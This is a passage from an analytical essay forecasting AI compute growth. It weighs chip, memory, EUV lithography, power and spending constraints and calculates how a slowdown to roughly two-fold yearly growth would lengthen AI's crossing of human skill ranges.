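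Chip factories make many chips at once on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Patel estimates that filling a gigawatt of data center capacity with Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip family, takes about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 made with the older 5-nanometer process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3-nanometer process is one of the most advanced in use.

Until recently, AI chips used only a small share of advanced wafers. In early 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, could produce about 2.2 million wafers a year with the two processes. Epoch AI calculated that all the H100s expected that year would take only about 5% of the 5-nanometer capacity. At Patel's rate, 2.2 million wafers would make about 36 gigawatts of chips, so current AI chip production of 20 to 30 gigawatts a year would use more than half of that 2024 capacity.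 TSMC has expanded since then, but its total wafer capacity grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Epoch AI thought growth might rise to 27% a year if TSMC invested much more. AI chip production can no longer grow quickly just by taking wafers that used to go to phones and computers. Patel says that TSMC is sold out and that Nvidia is now its largest customer.

TSMC then joins the finished processor to its memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. This step was the main bottleneck in 2023 and 2024, but it has been easier to expand than wafer production. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to 34,000 a year later, and announced growth of 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000 a month by the end of that year. Packaging is also becoming harder as chips get more complex. In *Compute Forecast*, a study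 for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Dean (2025) expected raw packaging capacity to double every year but usable output to grow only 1.65-fold a year.

Memory is the tightest constraint in 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of DRAM memory chips placed beside the processor. One of the newest stacks delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, at least about 20 times as much as ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge. With ordinary memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. But high-bandwidth memory stores only a quarter to a third as much per wafer as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI takes the place of three or four gigabytes for phones and laptops.

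The memory shortage began with a slump in 2023, when memory makers lost money, and for several years they built almost no new factories. They started again only after AI demand had pushed prices up. A factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. The price of ordinary memory has roughly tripled, and memory accounts for about 30% of big technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

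Some of the extra memory for AI is being diverted from consumer devices, which still account for more than half of memory demand, according to Patel. In March 2026, Patel projected that higher memory prices would cut phone sales from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. This would free less memory than an equal drop spread across all models, because most of the lost sales would be of cheap and mid-range phones, which contain less memory.

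### Lithography

Patel expects the main bottleneck to move to lithography by 2028 or 2029. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Advanced processors and advanced memory depend on them.

A 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. The 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips therefore need 1.1 million passes, and the other processors and the memory bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

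One machine thus makes enough chips each year for about 290 megawatts of computing capacity. If those chips did as much computing per watt as the ones in Colossus 2, they would match about 340,000 H100s. In a single 100-day run, they could do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the training compute of Grok 4.

ASML can make about 70 EUV machines a year. In March 2026 Patel expected it to make 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. With the 250 to 300 machines already in use, the world would then have about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Production is hard to speed up because each machine depends on thousands of specialized suppliers. Zeiss, for instance, makes the mirrors in small numbers, and very few people there know how to make them.

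ASML now plans to expand its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's investor newsletter, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. From a base of 70, that means about 91 machines instead of 80. The 11 extra machines would add only about 3 gigawatts of chips a year.

### When compute growth falls below two-fold

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, combines these limits to project that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth has already slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, and in the projection it falls to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of lithography.

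The last figure comes from an earlier draft by Europe 2031, which used a logistic curve to extend a new AI Futures Project estimate of 300 gigawatts in 2030 by one year. A logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The result was 373 gigawatts, or 1.24 times the 2030 estimate. The 1.25-fold growth therefore comes mostly from the choice of curve and not from a separate calculation about chip factories in 2031.

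Growth in compute is growth in power multiplied by growth in computing per watt. For AI chips, computing per watt has improved 1.26- to 1.4-fold a year, and data from whole sites give a similar range. The record computing capacity of a single data center has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record power 2.3-fold, which implies that computing per watt grew 1.4-fold. For an older set of systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power doubled, a 1.25-fold gain in computing per watt.

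If computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, compute grows less than two-fold a year once power grows less than 1.43-fold. If it improves 1.26-fold, the threshold is 1.59-fold. The table below shows when compute growth falls below two-fold. Its power figures for 2026 to 2029 are interpolated to fit the starting value, the current growth rate, and the totals for 2030 and 2031. All totals are for the end of the year.

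| Year | AI capacity (gigawatts) | Growth in power | Growth in compute, 1.26-fold efficiency gain | Growth in compute, 1.4-fold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 66 | 2.20 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| 2027 | 112 | 1.70 | 2.14 | 2.38 |
| 2028 | 168 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| 2029 | 231 | 1.37 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| 2030 | 298 | 1.29 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| 2031 | 372 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

Annual growth in world compute falls below two-fold in 2028 with the slower efficiency gain and in 2029 with the faster one. Fitting a logistic curve through all the totals delays both dates by a year, because power grows only 1.8-fold in 2026 but its growth then slows more gradually. Epoch AI's November estimate that world compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year lies between the two paths.

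At the growth rates in the last column of the table, the one-time gains from longer training runs and larger shares of chips would also run out sooner. Even if companies used all of these gains, training compute could keep growing five-fold a year only until late 2030, instead of mid-2031. It would then grow about 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year.

Europe 2031 checked its forecast against the number of EUV machines. It assumed about 700 of them by 2031 and calculated that they could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. A simple calculation reproduces this estimate. A fleet that grows steadily from 275 machines to 700 over six years averages about 490, which gives 2,900 machine-years. At 3.5 machine-years per gigawatt, that is enough for about 840 gigawatts. If half of the paper's 780 to 870 gigawatts goes to AI, AI gets 390 to 430 gigawatts, more than the 373 in the forecast.

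The check shows that the forecast is possible, but not that growth has to slow that much. About 73 gigawatts are added in 2031 in the forecast, while 700 EUV machines could make 200 gigawatts of chips. Doubling world compute that year would take about 130 gigawatts of new AI chips with the faster efficiency gain (64% of what the machines could produce) or 175 gigawatts with the slower one (88%). If AI got half of the machines' output, compute would grow 1.7- to 1.9-fold. For compute to double in 2031, AI would therefore have to take most of the world's advanced chip production, or EUV machines would have to produce considerably more than Patel assumes.

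### How firm these limits are

The chip industry could increase the supply of AI chips in several ways. Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in EUV machines, which ASML has made considerably faster over the years. Memory makers are working on stacking memory cells vertically within a chip, which would produce far more memory per EUV pass, but Patel expects this only at the end of the decade or early in the next. Companies could also make AI chips in older factories that don't need EUV machines. On paper, Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 from 2020 is about a third as fast as a recent chip at the same precision, but Patel says the gap is larger in practice. Patel thinks companies may use the older factories if they are desperate enough. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that if TSMC used all its most advanced capacity for AI chips until 2030, the largest possible training run would be about ten times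 bigger.

Past forecasts have been more accurate about chips than about power. In April 2025 Dean projected that by the end of the year the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents, drawing 15 gigawatts. The actual totals were about 20 million and 30 gigawatts. This is a reason to take the chip limits more seriously than the electricity limits. Dean expected a shortage of advanced wafers to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power of new chips would then grow 1.7-fold a year.

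Electricity could still be the first constraint in some places. Fortune (2025) reported Goldman Sachs's warning that strain on the US grid could severely limit the industry's growth. Europe 2031 forecasts that slightly under 70% of AI capacity will be in the United States in 2031. That would be about 255 gigawatts, a fifth of the country's total generating capacity when Epoch AI studied the question. At the end of the decade, the US would have to add about 50 gigawatts a year for AI alone, about twice the average of 25 gigawatts of gas plants it added each year during its gas boom from 2000 to 2010. Patel thinks this kind of growth is achievable, partly because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips, but he calls the shortage of electricians and other workers a "humongous" constraint.

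The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It also thinks investment in energy equipment and chip factories could lead to higher growth after 2030. Patel guesses that chip production may catch up with demand by 2035. Compute growth could therefore be slow for only several years, if companies keep paying for the expansion.

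## Limits on spending, and longer construction times

Bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest. The cost of frontier runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, while price-performance is improving 1.49-fold. If budgets stop rising, training compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves.

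### Growth when budgets level off

Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated the size of that drop in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. He tracked the training system, meaning all the chips a company can use together to train one model.

| Year | Training system | FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's, about 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10^18 | not estimated |
| 2024 | Grok 3's and GPT-4.5's, about 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
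| 2026 | OpenAI's in Abilene, 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | not estimated | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, computing speed grows about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. From 2024 to 2026, cost grows 2.35-fold a year, while price-performance grows 1.42-fold a year, which is close to its long-run trend. Nesov considers $140 billion for a 2028 system borderline plausible. The $770 billion system probably can't be built unless AI has become far more useful by 2030.

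Suppose the cost stays at $140 billion after 2028. Compute then grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. That is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.55, so the same progress in compute takes almost four times as long. Between 2022 and 2028 training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster. Repeating that at the slower rate takes

log10(2,000) / log10(1.4) = 3.30 / 0.146 = 22.6 years,

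or until about 2050.

Nesov's projection for the largest system in 2026 was close, since SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 can do about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP a second, slightly more than he projected. The 2028 system looks less certain. It would need about 5 gigawatts, and Nesov wrote in the comments that 2 gigawatts at one site was more likely by then. Microsoft's Fairwater campus should have 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, so a 5-gigawatt system would probably have to combine several sites.

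A commenter on the post estimated a faster long-run rate from the supply of chips. In this estimate, compute grows with chip production, the computing power of each square millimeter of chip, and the share of the world's chips used in one training run. For the first three years, the commenter expected these to grow 1.65-fold, 1.35-fold and 1.5-fold a year, which multiply to about 3.3-fold. After that, the share stops rising and AI has used up the spare capacity in chip factories. With production growing 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold, compute then grows about 1.55-fold a year.

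The commenter suggested that part of the disagreement came from profit margins. A calculation based on today's prices includes Nvidia's large margin, which would shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that avoidable margins are at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so eliminating them would save less than three of the 22 years.

But Nesov accepted that budgets wouldn't stay completely flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If the largest AI companies' yearly budgets also triple by 2050, and a training system takes two years' budget, a system that year could cost $840 billion. Spending would then grow roughly 1.1-fold a year. Combined with 1.4-fold yearly growth in price-performance, this also gives about 1.55-fold yearly growth in compute,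 and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

The agreement on 1.55-fold is only modest evidence, since both sides chose round numbers for the next two decades. Nesov also doesn't expect spending to grow steadily, because a slowdown could bankrupt many AI companies in the early 2030s, after which spending would grow faster from a lower base. The scenario also assumes that AI brings no transformative commercial success, which Nesov doesn't particularly expect but can't rule out.

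Even 1.4-fold growth could be too optimistic if chip improvement depends on rising sales. Another commenter argued that each further gain in chip efficiency takes more research than the one before, and chipmakers pay for research out of revenue. If spending on chips levels off, so will research budgets, and efficiency gains might fall to near zero. Nesov answered that price-performance has kept improving for decades even as the technical reasons for it changed. Chip research also takes many years to pay off, so the industry hasn't yet seen the results of the money invested since 2022. That delay makes the worry more serious for the 2040s than for the first few years after 2030, when chipmakers should still be benefiting from research done during the boom.

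### The time between a plan and a working cluster

Spending growth could slow even if investors have plenty of money left. In 2025 Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that it takes longer to learn whether a bigger project was worth the cost. Investors don't know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and being wrong would be extremely expensive, so they are more likely to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns on one step before paying for the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

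The length of each step depends on its lead time, the time between planning a new model and deploying it. Lead time increases with the amount of compute, because a company has to wait first for chips, then for buildings and power, and eventually for new chip factories.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
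| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Some of these times come from particular projects. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100 chips when it expanded a research cluster. A chipmaker upgrading a factory waits 12 to 18 months for new equipment, mostly from ASML, and then has to install it and get it working reliably. TSMC's new factory in Arizona is expected to take about three years to build, and permits can take several more years.

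Taken together, the estimates imply that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

A simple rule gives roughly the same dates. Suppose the growth that takes one year at the 2025 scale takes two years at ten times that scale and three years at a hundred times. Investment then grows 2.2-fold a year at $15 billion, about 1.5-fold at $150 billion and 1.3-fold at $1 trillion. Under this rule, longer lead times alone would slow spending growth below the rate needed to double compute each year, well before OpenAI had a trillion-dollar cluster.

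Edelman and Ho give several reasons why the delay might be shorter. Better benchmarks could show investors what a model is worth before anyone deploys it. Companies can start applying for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. A government could pay for a crash program, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI thinks the effect could be half as large as its main estimate. Under the simple rule above, that would move the trillion-dollar cluster to 2033. The argument applies to a company's total compute, not to single training runs.

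So far, OpenAI has grown much faster than this forecast. It roughly tripled its data centers' power capacity in 2025 and expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. One estimate in the discussion under Nesov's post is about $50 billion per gigawatt, including buildings. At that price, twelve gigawatts would cost about $600 billion, while 2.2-fold growth from $15 billion would have reached only about $110 billion by the end of 2027, even with no delays.

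One reason is that AI companies have committed to new compute long before they know the returns. Seven contracts for computing capacity commit Anthropic to about $630 billion, and 70% of that can't be canceled (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). An amended filing put the company's total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). That total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments.

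But contracts don't speed up construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The lead times in the table therefore still matter, but mostly as limits on construction, since investors have been much less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected.

### Capital spending in 2026 and after

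Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, such as data centers and their chips. The market researcher TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion on such assets in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion of it. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

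Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a longer series for the largest cloud companies, with analysts' average forecasts through 2030. The last column below shows how fast the companies' total compute would grow with that spending, assuming that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a constant share of spending goes to AI computing, and the companies keep every chip they have bought since 2020.

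| Year | Capital spending | Growth in spending | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.73 | 2.2 |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.87 | 2.4 |
| 2027 | about $1.1 trillion | 1.42 | 2.2 |
| 2028 | about $1.2 trillion | 1.09 | 1.8 |
| 2029 | about $1.1 trillion | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 2030 | about $1.2 trillion | 1.09 | 1.6 |

The calculation understates growth in 2025 because AI's share of spending was rising. World AI compute tripled that year. The result for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth in the year to November. Under analysts' forecasts, growth falls below two-fold in 2028. This nearly agrees with the projections from chip and electricity supply, in which it does so in 2028 or 2029.

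Compute also keeps growing more than 1.4-fold a year for several years after spending levels off. At the end of a boom, the chips companies buy in a year add a lot to those they already own, even if spending hasn't grown. Nesov's calculation doesn't include this effect because it follows the cost of a single training system. If a company kept using its older chips alongside new ones, its compute growth would slow more gradually.

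Analysts' forecasts of spending in 2027 may be too low. The four largest American companies planned at the beginning of 2026 to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised their plans by roughly $90 billion. Goldman Sachs expects five American companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, above the average forecast of $1.1 trillion (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026). *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects investment by a group of six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. TrendForce has raised its forecast of 2027 spending growth at the nine companies it tracks from 50% to 60%, which would bring their total to more than $1.5 trillion.

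But some of this money will pay for higher prices rather than more computing. TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of an AI server rack, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The memory shortage is a major cause. If a server costs more for the same performance, price-performance improves more slowly, and compute grows less than one would expect from the spending figures.

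The companies are also running out of spare cash. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has paid its running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion of it over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. To spend $1 trillion in 2027, the four would need roughly $270 billion more than in 2026, over four times that $62 billion, and would have to earn it, borrow it or sell shares.

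Investors' patience varies by company. Chittum (2026) writes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting its third-quarter results. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but search advertising had grown slowly, which was a large part of the reason for the fall. Microsoft's shares rose after its own results, and its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive insisted that the company could fund its plans, which include "meaningfully more" spending in 2027.

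### How long two-fold growth could last

Over several years, growth in compute is roughly growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.43-fold a year (2 / 1.4) for compute to double each year. That is about what analysts expect for 2027, but much more than they expect afterwards. For compute to grow four-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.86-fold a year.

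World output, taken here as $120 trillion in 2026 and growing 3% a year after inflation, gives a rough idea of how long either could continue. The $957 billion that TrendForce's nine companies are spending is 0.8% of that output. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from houses to factories, so AI spending equal to 10% of output would be about 40% of all investment. The table shows the first year in which AI spending would pass 10% of output.

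| Yearly gain in price-performance | Spending growth for two-fold compute | Passes 10% of output | Spending growth for four-fold compute | Passes 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 1.34 | 2036 | 2.68 | 2029 |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 2034 | 2.86 | 2029 |
| 1.2 | 1.67 | 2032 | 3.33 | 2029 |
| 1.0 (no improvement) | 2.00 | 2030 | 4.00 | 2028 |

With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, two-fold growth in compute would cost about $4 trillion in 2030, or 3% of world output. The world could afford that, but the companies in Vanguard's series would have to spend $3.2 trillion that year, far more than the $1.2 trillion analysts forecast.

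Growing the world's compute four-fold a year would require spending $2.7 trillion in 2027, nearly twice TrendForce's forecast, and almost $8 trillion in 2028. Spending can't sustain that rate for more than two or three years, though training runs can still grow that fast for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute.

The table also shows that if the price-performance of chips stopped improving, the cost of two-fold growth would pass 10% of world output in 2030, four years sooner. Two-fold growth during the 2030s therefore depends on both rising budgets and steady progress in chips. The two would probably slow together if chipmakers fund their research out of sales.

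### Whether AI could pay for its own growth

The best argument against a slowdown is that AI companies' revenue is growing faster than their compute. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tully. In the second quarter it earned about $2 for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue that quarter rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

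At those rates the two companies together earn about $108 billion a year. Goldman Sachs estimates that the five American cloud companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their spending. Only some of the $108 billion counts toward that, because the cloud companies receive just what the two developers pay them for computing. But the cloud companies also sell their own AI services, so $300 billion doesn't look out of reach.

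Paying for continued two-fold growth would be much harder. Such growth would cost $4 trillion in 2030, and the two developers' revenue would have to rise about 2.5-fold a year for four years to match that. The real requirement is lower, because other companies also earn money from AI and the cost of a server can be earned back over several years (Google expects its servers to last six). But it would still be trillions of dollars a year in new revenue.

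Anthropic's revenue growth has already begun to slow, from about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters to about 1.5-fold between the second and third, when the company also returned to an operating loss. Even 1.5-fold growth per quarter is about five-fold a year, so growth could slow a lot more and still keep up. OpenAI is still far from covering its costs. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

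How much revenue AI can bring in depends on what it can do. Nesov reasons that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in about $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies' products do. That could support one company building 5 gigawatts of data centers every two years for about $200 billion, but not a trillion-dollar budget. If AI can do a substantial part of people's jobs, the relevant market is the world's wages, which are tens of trillions of dollars a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have already reached $100 billion, although neither had reached it alone by the third quarter of 2026.

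One reader argued that revenue will partly drive investment, because investors can see what earlier spending has earned before they pay for more. Anyone forecasting investment should therefore forecast revenue too. That seems right, and it means spending could change direction quickly. A few quarters of weak sales would make it hard to raise money for a further increase, while continued growth near the 2026 rate would make the flat forecasts for 2028 to 2030 much too low.

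AI could also raise the limit by making the whole economy grow faster. GATE, an economic model of AI investment, implies that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about a fifth of world output. Epoch AI calls this result dubious. The model leaves out most of the delays in building data centers and chip factories.

Faster economic growth would prolong two-fold growth in compute far more than four-fold growth. If world output grew 10% a year instead of 3%, the spending needed for two-fold growth would pass 10% of output in 2036 instead of 2034. If output grew 30% a year, that wouldn't happen until the 2050s. But even then, the spending needed for four-fold growth would pass 10% of output in 2030, only one year later than in the table. An economy growing 30% a year would also probably need AI that already does much of the work of human experts. AI would then have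 crossed the human range for many skills before the extra money was available.

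## Crossing times recomputed at two-fold growth

If training compute grows two-fold a year instead of four- or five-fold, AI takes 2 to 2.3 times as long to cross the human range at a skill. A crossing that would have taken one to three years would take two to seven. This assumes that each order of magnitude of raw compute still comes with as much algorithmic progress as before.

### The stretch factor

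The stretch factor is the crossing time, W / log10(g), under slow growth divided by the crossing time under fast growth:

stretch factor = (W / log10(g slow)) / (W / log10(g fast)) = log10(g fast) / log10(g slow)

Slowing compute growth from four-fold to two-fold a year exactly doubles the crossing time, because two years of doubling match one year of quadrupling. This stretch factor is the ratio of the base-10 logarithms of the two growth rates, 0.602 / 0.301. The width of the human range appears in both crossing times, so it cancels. The factor is 2.32 when growth slows from five-fold and 2.17 when it slows from 4.5-fold.

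A slowdown should stretch the crossing by the same factor whatever the width of the skill range, which is useful because estimates of the width run from 0.7 to 3.4 orders of magnitude. Two people who expect a skill to take one year and three years at the recent pace disagree three-fold about its width, but they should agree on this factor. With a factor of 2 to 2.32, the crossing would take between two years (1 × 2) and about seven (3 × 2.32).

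*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches the same rule for a different measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. At 50% success, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, halving the yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude halves the growth of the time horizon, so a fall from four-fold to two-fold growth would turn a seven-month doubling time into 14 months. This only weakly supports the stretch factor, because algorithmic progress in the model also slows in step with compute.

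### Crossing times at each growth rate

The next table gives crossing times, in years, at constant growth rates. The two lowest rates are the long-run estimates for slowly rising budgets (1.55) and flat budgets (1.4).

| Growth factor | Orders of magnitude a year | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
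| 1.55 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.15 | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 |

Two-fold annual growth may be somewhat optimistic for the 2030s. Forecasts of chip and electricity supply imply that compute will grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, AI would take 7.8 to 9.8 years to cross a human skill range 2 orders of magnitude of compute wide.

Crossing times rise steeply once growth falls below two-fold. For a width of 2, which is a 100-fold increase in compute, slowing from five-fold to four-fold growth adds less than half a year, while slowing from two-fold to 1.4-fold adds seven years. A 100-fold increase always takes 6.6 doublings, but each doubling takes longer as growth slows. A doubling takes about five months at five-fold growth, one year at two-fold, two years at 1.4-fold and more than seven years at 1.1-fold.

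When growth is slow, the crossing time is almost inversely proportional to the yearly percentage increase. Halving that increase from 40% to 20% lengthens the crossing from 13.7 to 25.3 years. Halving it from 400% to 200% (five-fold to three-fold growth) lengthens it only from 2.9 to 4.2 years.

Small errors in a forecast of slow growth therefore change the crossing time a lot. If better energy efficiency were the only source of growth, crossing a width of 2 would take 19.9 years at the low estimate of 1.26-fold growth a year and 13.7 years at the high estimate of 1.4-fold.

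### Crossings that begin before the slowdown

Some skills will be partway through the human range when compute growth slows. Suppose AI has already spent u years crossing at the fast rate r1, in orders of magnitude a year. It has covered u × r1 of the width and must cover the rest at the slow rate r2:

**total crossing time = u + (W − u × r1) / r2**

Take a width of 2, with growth falling from 4.5-fold to two-fold one year after AI matches the average human. The first year covers 0.653 orders of magnitude and leaves 1.347. At 0.301 a year, the remainder takes 4.5 years, for a total of 5.5. The same calculation gives these totals, in years, for other head starts and final growth rates:

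| Years at 4.5-fold growth | Then two-fold | Then 1.55-fold | Then 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

With no slowdown, the crossing takes 3.1 years. Each year at the fast rate shortens the total by r1/r2 − 1 years, or 1.17 years when growth falls to two-fold. The saving is larger when the slowdown is more severe. Two years at the fast rate save 2.3 years if growth then falls to two-fold, and about seven years if it falls to 1.4-fold.

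The formula also gives the latest date by which AI must match the average human for a crossing to end before the slowdown. If growth stays at 4.5-fold until the end of 2030, that date is mid-2029 for a width of 1, about the end of 2027 for a width of 2, and mid-2026 for a width of 3. The crossing estimated from benchmarks should end in October 2027, over three years before the slowdown.

### A gradual slowdown

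Growth will probably fall from 4.5-fold to two-fold in stages, because longer runs, larger shares of chips and rising budgets will stop contributing at different times. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

Growth in frontier training compute has slowed once before. Epoch AI found that it fell to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018, but the 80% interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. If the next slowdown is as hard to date, AI could complete a W = 1 crossing before anyone is sure that growth has changed.

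To see how much a gradual change helps, we can assume that the yearly gain in orders of magnitude of compute falls in five equal steps from its level at 4.5-fold growth to its level at two-fold growth.

| Year of slowdown | Growth factor | Orders gained that year | Total orders gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.37 | 1.91 |
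| 5 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.21 |

A crossing with a width of 2 orders of magnitude that begins at the start of year 1 has 0.09 orders of magnitude left after four years, which takes another 0.3 years. The total is 4.3 years, compared with 6.6 if growth drops suddenly to two-fold. A width of 1 order of magnitude takes 1.8 years instead of 3.3, and a width of 3 takes 7.6 years instead of 10.

Over the five years, the gradual path provides 0.70 orders of magnitude more compute than a sudden drop would. At two-fold growth, adding that much compute takes 2.3 years, so the gradual path can shorten a crossing by at most 2.3 years. A crossing that begins after year 5 is not shortened at all and takes the full 6.6 years.

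Growth in the world's total AI compute is already slowing gradually. On the path that Europe 2031 projects, with energy efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, world compute grows ten-fold in 2.4 years from the start of 2026 and 100-fold in 6.1 years. If growth then stays at its 2031 rate, a 1,000-fold increase takes 10.2 years. Steady two-fold growth would take 3.3, 6.6 and 10 years to produce the same increases, so it approximates this path well over the whole decade. However, two-fold growth is too fast for crossings that begin at the end of the decade. At the 2031 rate of about 1.75-fold a year, a width of 2 (a 100-fold increase) takes 8.2 years rather than 6.6.

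AI progress may also lag behind compute. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to run much larger training runs, and researchers can keep finding better methods for a while with the compute they have. A lag of two or three years would be equivalent to two or three extra years at the fast rate. If the crossing began just as compute growth slowed, a width of 2 would take 4.3 years with a two-year lag and 3.1 years with a three-year lag, so the longer lag would remove almost all of the slowdown's effect. However, the lag estimate is one person's guess, and crossings that began after the lag would still take the full time.

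### Later starts and longer crossings

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If a milestone needs X more orders of magnitude of compute when growth slows, it arrives after X / r2 years instead of X / r1, so

delay = X × (1/r2 − 1/r1)

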